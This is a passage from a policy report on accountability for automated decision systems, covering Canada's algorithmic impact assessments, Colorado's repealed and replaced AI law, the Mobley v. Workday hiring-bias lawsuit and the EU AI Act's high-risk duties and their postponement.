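IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a member of Parliament, listed seven published assessments, more than any other department had at the time. Four of the seven systems used AI. All seven were rated Level II, although their tasks ranged from sorting visitors' requests to extend their stay to processing refugee sponsorships and looking for patterns of fraud. The systems may be equally risky, or the form may not distinguish well between different levels of risk. IRCC also reported that nobody in the department had been found in breach of the directive, and that it had scored perfectly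 on compliance in an internal government review. These results are weak evidence without an outside check, as the State Comptroller's review of New York's hiring law showed.

Departments are still filing assessments. IRCC published one for a study permit extension tool in November 2025, and its listing on the Open Government Portal shows a revision in March 2026. But revision dates don't reliably show whether departments keep their assessments current. Two of IRCC's older records and the Secretariat's record for a pilot of the hiring software Knockri were all modified on November 21 or 22, 2024, which looks more like a website clean-up than three reassessments.

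There appears to be no official comparison of the number of published assessments with the number of systems that need one. The closest thing is the federal AI Register, an early version of which the government had published by late November 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, staff assembled that version from existing sources, including the assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and documents released under access to information law.

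Dividing the number of assessments by the number of registered systems would not give a compliance rate, because the register lists AI systems, many of which may have nothing to do with decisions about individuals, while the assessments also cover software without AI. A registered system with no assessment may be exempt, too old to need one, still in testing, or in breach, and a reader can't tell which. The Cornell researchers called this same problem "null compliance" in New York. Because the register draws on the assessments, it is least likely to include a system that a department never assessed and nobody asked about.

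IRCC's web page *Uses of technology across the department* has a better format than the federal register. It lists the department's automated tools in a table, with a column for each tool's assessment. If the federal register had such a column and gave the reason for every blank, anyone could look for missing assessments.

The register grew out of requests from people the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted during the directive's third review in 2022, who also wanted stronger oversight and assessments that were better and easier to find. Amendments in April 2023 added bias testing and widened the directive's scope, but the register took another two and a half years. According to the Government of Canada, the June 2025 amendments were meant to make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable and improve testing and monitoring. The Secretariat updated the assessment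 form to match, with more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The form now has 106 questions, up from 85 in an earlier version, which had 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation.

### Whether an assessment has ever stopped a system

No federal system is publicly known to have been stopped or redesigned because of its assessment. This is limited evidence that the assessments fail, because departments fill in the form at the design stage but publish only the final version, shortly before launch. The public therefore never sees the assessment if a high score leads a team to abandon its project, and sees only the lower score if a team changes the design to get one.

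The government could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing both versions of the assessment. A fall from 60% to 45% would be a success if the team had stopped using medical records, but not if someone had reconsidered whether the stakes were "very high". For now, the only visible effects are the duties that come with the impact level, such as a notice or a peer review.

### Officials who score their own projects

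The people who fill in the form usually want the project to go ahead. A senior economic analyst signed the insurance assessment, and the IRCC assessment lists only "various stakeholders". The Secretariat advises departments to use a team with a mix of expertise and to have supporting documents ready. It also oversees compliance but has published no programme for checking answers against the systems.

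Peer review is the main outside check, but it is required only from Level II, so a system that scores below Level II needs no review from outside the department. The department picks the reviewer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. For a model that assesses young foreigners' applications for working holidays and similar stays, IRCC chose data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes their task as validating both the assessment and the system's quality. They had the necessary skills and no stake in the project, but they worked for the same government. This arrangement is more independent than an internal audit but less independent than the review of Meta's advertisements, where the Justice Department could reject the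 company's candidate.

Another problem is that a department may not know the answers for software it bought. The form asks, for example, whether the algorithm will keep learning as people use it, which a vendor knows but a customer may not. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on the risk questions it makes a system look safer when the vendor discloses less or the department asks fewer questions, which can lower the system's impact level.

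Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would reverse this incentive, because a department could then lower its score by getting the facts from the vendor. The directive already gives departments some leverage. When they use proprietary software, they must make sure that the government keeps the right to test it for an audit or investigation and to bring in outside experts. But they can complete the questionnaire without exercising that right.

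### The case for a short form

Despite these faults, there is a good argument for a questionnaire that officials actually complete. No government could examine every program that sorts applications or summarises files as thoroughly as Amsterdam examined its one model. A form with mostly fixed answers takes little effort to complete, and governments can use it to reserve thorough examinations for the systems that seem to need them.

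A published form also lets outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can add up the insurance department's points, see that one doubtful answer kept the model at Level I, and notice that the department had consulted nobody outside the federal government. In New York City, the State Comptroller found in 2026 that city agencies relied on voluntary assessments and self-reported inventories. Canada's departments also report on themselves, but they must do so publicly and in a common format. Colorado, however, has repealed the impact assessment requirement in its AI law.

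The argument holds only if the form classifies systems correctly, because a system placed at Level I by mistake gets almost no further scrutiny. The easiest improvement would be for the Secretariat to pick a few Level I assessments at random each year, have someone outside the department who is given access to the system answer the same questions, and publish both scores.

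## Colorado's repealed AI law and the lawsuit against Workday

Canada's impact assessments cover only the government's own systems. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring private companies in many industries to conduct them, but repealed it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. The replacement gives people rights when software contributes to a decision about them, but doesn't require anyone to check the software for bias. Checking for bias now happens mainly through discrimination lawsuits. The best-known one, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023, and the court hasn't yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates.

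### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered high-risk systems, meaning AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or health care. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included both unlawful differences in treatment and unlawful disparate impact.

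A developer had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, what the system's known limits were and how it had tested for discrimination. A developer that learned its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

A deployer had to have a risk management programme and write an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and data, the risk of discrimination, the steps to reduce that risk, and plans for monitoring. The deployer also had to review each system yearly and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days. Many companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments.

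If a company had done all this, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The assessments would have been less open than Canada's, because the attorney general could have demanded to see them but the public could not, and no outsider would have had to check them.

### Why the act never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections* quotes his concern about its effect on "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements", and National Law Review reports that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. He also objected that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, although disparate impact rules in US employment law already applied regardless of intent. Businesses complained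 about the cost of the new duties. Consumer, labour and civil rights groups wanted to keep them, because people often don't know that software helped turn them down and cannot test it themselves.

Lawmakers could not agree on a revision, and in August 2025 they moved the start date to June 30, 2026. The federal government added pressure in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order cited Colorado's act as an example and claimed that it could force models to produce false results. The act covered only unlawful differences in selection rates, which generally exclude those an employer can justify as job-related. It did not require equal rates, which would have made the order's worry fair.

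An executive order cannot repeal a state law. This one instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on April 27. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer. Enforcement therefore stopped before any court had ruled on whether the act was lawful.

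The legislature passed a replacement on May 12, and Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the decision to rewrite the act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on a revision since 2024 and that the new bill had broad bipartisan support.

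### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duties to look for bias and keeps most of the duties to the person affected:

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required | None; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | None |
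| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons for the decision | The decision and the tool's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction of data | Required | Required for facts, but not for scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |
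| Records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation | The same, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law, SB 26-189, applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This is broader than New York's test for hiring tools, but the law excludes advertising and tools that only summarise information for a human. Insurers covered by the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant, and most health care organisations are exempt except when they act as employers.

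Rejected applicants will be able to find out which tool the employer used, who made it, and what types of personal data it used. They can correct a wrong employment date but can't demand a change to a "low" score. The employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells applicants that it is withholding them.

Human review is potentially the strongest right, because the reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, must not simply defer to the software and must have the power to overturn the decision. The weak point is the phrase "commercially reasonable". If an employer rejects 5,000 applicants and 500 of them ask for a review, the reviews would take 125 hours at 15 minutes each. The employer could argue that this is unreasonable, and the law sets no figure for what is reasonable.

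Even good reviews will not reliably reveal bias, because each reviewer looks at one person's file and the new law does not require anyone to compare groups.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee, which suggests that it expects few investigations. The attorney general must publish the number of enforcement actions and warnings each January from 2028, but that requirement expires at the start of 2030, along with the 60-day grace period. Until then, the attorney general doesn't have to give the grace period to companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly.

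SB 26-189 does more for people who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable, divides fault between them, and makes a developer liable only when the customer used the tool as intended. It also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. For this reason, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

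### Where the new law stands

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The first draft appeared on August 11, 2026. According to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, the draft offered a low and a high threshold for when a tool's output counts as more than a trivial factor. The choice between them could bring many tools under the law or leave them out.

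A second draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". This promise gives companies little reason to hurry, and Crenshaw reasonably objects that it is not binding and that the office has not defined those terms.

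The final rules do not appear to have been published by late November. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's case could delay the January 1 start date (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Mills reported in October that the case was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). However, the suit challenged the old act, and no court is known to have blocked the new one. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date (*A view from DC*, 2026).

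### Mobley's claim

The lawsuit against Workday shows what discrimination law can do when nobody has a duty to assess a system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them had turned him down. One job closely matched the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied, which suggests that no person read the application.

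The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024), the court found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that he had not made clear whose use of the tools was discriminatory. Mobley added detail, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of the disparate impact case proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

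The discrimination statutes cover employers, employment agencies and agents of employers. Workday argued that it only sells software and that the statutes don't apply to it. Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for its customers. But she ruled that a vendor can be an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants.

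Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case. A vendor sells a tool knowing that it will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were not liable as an agent, nobody would be.

This does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the employer is responsible, not the spreadsheet's maker, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. In practice, the effects of an employer's own criteria and of the software can be hard to separate. An employer might filter out people who lack a certain degree and then rank the rest by Workday's score. Workday could be liable for the effects of its score but not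 of the filter, so the plaintiffs need evidence that separates those effects.

### The age claim and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people with the same claim can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied since September 24, 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

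Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

At this stage the plaintiffs only needed to plausibly allege that they had faced the same practice, so the order is not evidence that the software is biased. They also did not have to show that they were qualified for each job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough to ask for an order stopping the practice, but each person might have to prove much more to win damages.

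An appeals court could still throw out the age claim, although the race and disability claims rest on other statutes. Federal appeals courts for two other regions have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Lin disagreed in March 2026. HR Dive reports that she rejected Workday's argument that the statute does not cover applicants because Congress had tried and failed to add them. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the age claim could be thrown out after several more years of litigation.

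Law360 also reports that the plaintiffs kept their California law claims in June because Workday is headquartered there. They added a sex discrimination claim in 2026, according to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026).

### What discovery reveals

Discovery, in which each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence it controls, can produce facts that a published audit would not. The court ordered Workday to identify the employers that used its AI features, as The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* reports. Workday has since told the court that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. The researchers who searched for audits in New York could not tell which employers used such features and which did not.

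But a ruling on May 29, 2026 kept the most useful evidence out of reach. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe three parts of it:

- **Workday's own bias tests** stay secret under attorney-client privilege. Its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.
- **Customers' applicant data** also stays out of reach, because Workday stores it but has no right to obtain it on demand.
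- **Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce** must go to the plaintiffs. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so the reports may show what it knew about disparities.

The privilege ruling lets a company test its software, find bias, and keep the results from the people it may have harmed. Workday said in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct bias tests to keep the tests confidential. New York's audits are shallower, but their results must be public.

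Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to examine their systems, but it would not have given plaintiffs the results. A company that handed an assessment to the attorney general would have kept any legal privilege it had. The act would have had the advantage of letting the attorney general see the evidence without suing first.

The ruling on applicant data exposes a gap in responsibility between developer and deployer. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contracts give customers ownership of the data, but some employers told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. The court encouraged everyone to cooperate but did not order any of them to produce the records.

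### What a lawsuit costs in time and proof

The plaintiffs must prove that Workday's software causes a disparity. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court not to let the other claims proceed as a class action and to break up the age collective. It argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the collective, and that the three disputed features came from two different companies and were trained on different data. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

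These problems are serious, but they stem partly from who holds the data. Workday had earlier confirmed that, with a customer's consent, it could identify the score an applicant received from Candidate Skills Match, one of the features. The problem of missing ages can also be overcome, since Lin has suggested estimating them from graduation years or work history.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had turned on a disputed feature. This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose that employers interview these shares of applicants:

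| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |
| Feature on | 10% | 7% | 0.70 |

In this example the feature creates a substantial disparity, but an older applicant who applies to 100 employers of each kind would expect nine interviews from one kind and seven from the other. Nobody could detect that difference from personal experience, and people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report mostly rejections from both kinds. A proper test would compare many older and younger applicants with the feature on and off. To run that test, the plaintiffs need the records that the May ruling left with the employers.

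Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity, they could still lose. In age cases the defendant only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) records that Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in June 2021, that the commission dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and that he sued three months later. The hearing on Workday's latest motions is set for March 9, 2027, nearly six years after the first complaint. The software has changed since the lawsuit began, and two of the three disputed features come from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in 2024.

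Some of the delay is the plaintiffs' fault. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed this and were discussing bringing in the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large advocacy group for older Americans. A case against a company with more than 11,500 customers takes money and staff that few lawyers for job applicants have. If Lin breaks up the collective, its 15,000 members would each have to pursue the age claim alone, and most would probably give up.

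The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley's argument about vendors in 2024, but its retreat from disparate impact cases makes further help unlikely.

Colorado's new law could make future lawsuits easier to start. From January 2027, rejected applicants there can find out whether a covered tool influenced the decision and who made the tool. Workday says most of the 15,000 lack this evidence. Applicants who sue would still need the records of thousands of others to show that the tool treats older people worse.

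## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Almost four years into their case, the plaintiffs suing Workday still lack the records they need to test its software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, will require developers of hiring software to check it for bias and document the work before they sell it. These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. Nobody has had to comply yet, so this section judges the duties by following an imagined tool through them.

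### Which hiring tools are high-risk

Suppose a software company sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores CVs against a job description and shows the recruiter the ten best. The software company is the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", and the chain is the deployer. The chain would take over the developer's duties if it put its own brand on the tool or substantially modified it.

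Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applications among the high-risk uses. The EU test is harder to avoid than New York's, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a ranking tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself change the classification. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the rules may also apply to a US company that assesses candidates in the EU.

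A tool on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk and only does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews or confirms that a lawyer belongs to the bar. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Scoring CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

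The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons and enter the tool in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the database entry, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form. Outsiders will therefore have a list of tools whose developers claimed an exemption, which the researchers in New York lacked. But a developer doesn't have to register a tool it believes isn't on the Annex III list.

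### What the developer must do before the sale

Under Article 9, the developer must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so while the tool is in use. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, the imagined tool might mark down applicants with career breaks, which would hurt mothers and carers, and recruiters might misuse it by rejecting everyone outside the top ten without reading their CVs. The developer tests the tool against measures and thresholds that it sets itself, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

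Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The developer must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps against them. If the tool was trained on ten years of hiring decisions, for example, the developer has to consider whether those decisions were fair. But the Act sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule and doesn't choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates, so the same tool could pass one developer's test and fail another's.

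Article 11 requires a technical file, which the developer must keep for ten years. Article 12 requires the tool to log events automatically so that someone can trace a problem later. The developer and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a discrimination case. The age claim against Workday, for example, covers applications since 2020.

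Article 13 requires instructions that explain the tool's limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the scores, guard against trusting them too much, and override them. This works well for the ten applicants on the recruiter's screen, but if 500 people applied, a person reviews the other 490 scores only if the recruiter scrolls down.

### Conformity assessment

Before selling the tool, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure manufacturers use under EU product law to show that products such as toys and lifts meet legal requirements. For some products, an outside testing organisation called a notified body does the assessment. For hiring tools, the developer does it alone, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The same applies to every other use in Annex III except biometrics, such as face recognition.

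Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the three parts of the self-assessment. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical file shows the tool meets them too, and that its design process matches the file. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the start do not.

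| Step | Who does it | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (Art. 6) | Developer | Authority, on request |
| Risk management and bias checks (Arts. 9–10) | Developer | Authority, on request |
| Technical file (Art. 11) | Developer | Authority, on request |
| Logs (Arts. 12, 19, 26) | Developer and deployer | Authority, on request |
| Conformity assessment (Art. 43) | Developer | Authority, on request |
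| Registration (Art. 49) | Developer; also deployers that are public authorities | The public |
| Human oversight in use (Art. 26) | Deployer | Authority, if it investigates |
| Rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Some deployers | Authority, always |
| Serious incident report (Art. 73) | Developer | Authority, always |

In audit terms, this is an internal audit backed by a legal penalty. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A small developer with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000 for such a breach. The authority can demand the technical file and the training data, and in some cases the source code. This is much more access than Guidehouse had at Meta, but the authority has to select a tool to inspect before it can use that access.

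The public will see less. The database entry contains the tool's purpose, the declaration and the instructions. The instructions need to give the tool's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so applicants may learn less about bias from them than from a New York audit.

The practical case for self-assessment is that the developer knows the tool best and that notified bodies would need time and staff to examine thousands of tools. Under Article 43, the Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

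Outside assessment can also fail, as it did with breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires surprise inspections for such devices. One fraud can't establish how often certification fails, but it shows that checking documents can miss what is in the product. Checking a CV tool's technical file could also miss bias unless somebody reruns the tool.

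### After the sale

The supermarket chain must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and watch for problems. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. Before using such a system on its own staff, such as for promotions, it must tell them and their representatives, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision, much as in Colorado from 2027.

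The developer must keep collecting and analysing data on how the tool performs. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, which leaves developers three months to use them.

A bigger difficulty is that the chain holds the applicants' records. The Act requires deployers to inform developers of problems "where relevant" but does not clearly entitle developers to those records. The Workday case stalled over the same issue.

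A developer that learns of a serious incident normally has 15 days to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could qualify. But a developer may not discover such discrimination if it never compares the tool's results across groups after the sale.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

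Some deployers must also assess how their use of a system could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* links to areas such as education, healthcare, social services and housing. These deployers must assess every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity. The duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The supermarket chain has no such duty, but a city that bought the CV tool would have to assess it. A bank would have to assess its credit model but not its CV tool, even if the CV tool were more likely to discriminate.

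The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must contain. For a bank that scores loan applications, they could look like this:

1. **The process:** the model scores each application, and staff decide the borderline cases.
2. **The period and frequency of use:** every working day, for three years.
3. **The people affected:** all applicants, and particularly recent migrants with short credit histories.
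4. **The specific risks to them:** the model may treat a short history as a bad one. The bank must take the developer's information into account here.
5. **Human oversight:** who reviews the scores, and how the instructions say they should do it.
6. **The response if something goes wrong:** who can suspend the model, and how an applicant can complain.

The bank must do this assessment before it first uses the model, and update the assessment when something changes. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one the developer has done. It then sends the results to the authority using a template that the EU's AI Office has to write.

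The authority doesn't have to approve the assessment, and it isn't scored. In Canada a high score means a human must make the final decision, whereas the bank's duties stay the same whatever the bank finds. Public authorities must put a summary of the findings in the EU database, but a bank doesn't have to publish anything. Skipping the assessment also isn't on the Act's list of breaches with EU-wide maximum fines, so the penalty depends mostly on national law.

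The GDPR's data protection impact assessment overlaps with the assessment in Article 27. It applies to private employers too, so the supermarket chain would probably have to do one for the CV tool. It must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which Amsterdam's Participation Council thought its city had got wrong. The six items in Article 27 don't include that question, but they do require the deployer to consider particular groups and what happens after a failure.

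The rights assessment originally had to "complement" the data protection assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them. This saves work, but the copied text may not fit the new question, as in Canada's employment insurance assessment.

Amsterdam's welfare model is probably the best available test of such assessments. It went through three of them before a live pilot exposed its faults. The city wasn't using the EU's template, which may turn out to contain better questions, but assessors can't use any template to report results that nobody has measured.

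### Using sensitive data to test for bias

Testing a tool for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity, which the GDPR generally prohibits processing. The ban covers "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. It does not cover sex or age, so developers could already test for bias by either under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments, in a new Article 4a, extend it to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The reasoning is that deployers can also introduce bias and tools outside the high-risk list can also discriminate. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Commission wanted to relax the condition that the processing be "strictly necessary", but lawmakers restored it.

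Anyone using the exception must meet six conditions. Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The user must limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes. Only authorised people may have access. The user must not pass the data to other parties. The user must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The user must also record why using the data was necessary.

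Two of these conditions could make good audits harder. Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop the supermarket chain from giving applicants' ethnicity to the developer or to an independent auditor. The developer or auditor could instead have the chain run their tests and return only totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, but they would have to trust those totals. Early deletion is a problem because bias can return in a different form, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot, and a deployer that had deleted its data would need to collect it again to notice.

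The exception also doesn't provide the data. Applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity, and such refusals left large gaps in New York's audits. Article 4a expressly places no duty to test on deployers, or on developers of systems that aren't high-risk, so the supermarket chain is now allowed, but not required, to check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group.

### The AI Office and national authorities

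Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already supervised general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The 2026 amendments make it solely responsible for many systems built on such models if the same company or group made both the model and the system. It is also solely responsible for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

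Who supervises the CV tool therefore depends on who made the underlying model. If the software company built the tool on somebody else's model, a national authority supervises both the company and the supermarket chain. If a large AI company sells a CV tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises that company and a national authority supervises the chain. A national financial regulator would normally supervise a bank's credit model.

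This arrangement puts the largest companies under a supervisor that can examine the model as well as the product. The AI Office can inspect offices, order access to a system, appoint outside auditors and fine companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office will receive serious incident reports from the developers it supervises and can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. But evidence of harm will often emerge at the deployer, which a different authority supervises. If that authority suspects the developer, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

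Equality bodies, the public organisations that enforce discrimination law, can get documents about a system from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the developer or deployer if necessary. If an equality body takes up a rejected applicant's case, this could spare the applicant much of what Mobley's lawyers have had to do.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. According to the amending regulation, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. Parliament similarly said the delay would allow standards and other support to be in place (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). EU institutions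 describe the changes as simplification without deregulation, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (*Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*). The regulation also added a ban on AI tools that undress people in images.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the delay solves nothing. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The main duties are largely intact, but that is a reason for criticism only if they are excessive, and nobody will have good evidence on that until companies start to comply.

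A stronger objection is that the high-risk duties will not apply to systems that reach the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the software company first sells its CV tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the duties, and those customers will be exempt from the deployer's duties too. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. The exemption also gives them a reason to leave an old design alone rather than improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

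The official reasons for the delay are still credible, because without standards the software company and the authority would each have had to guess what counts as an adequate bias check. But the Commission could have published interim guidance on bias tests and let the simpler duties, such as registration and telling applicants, start on time.

### Are the standards and authorities ready?

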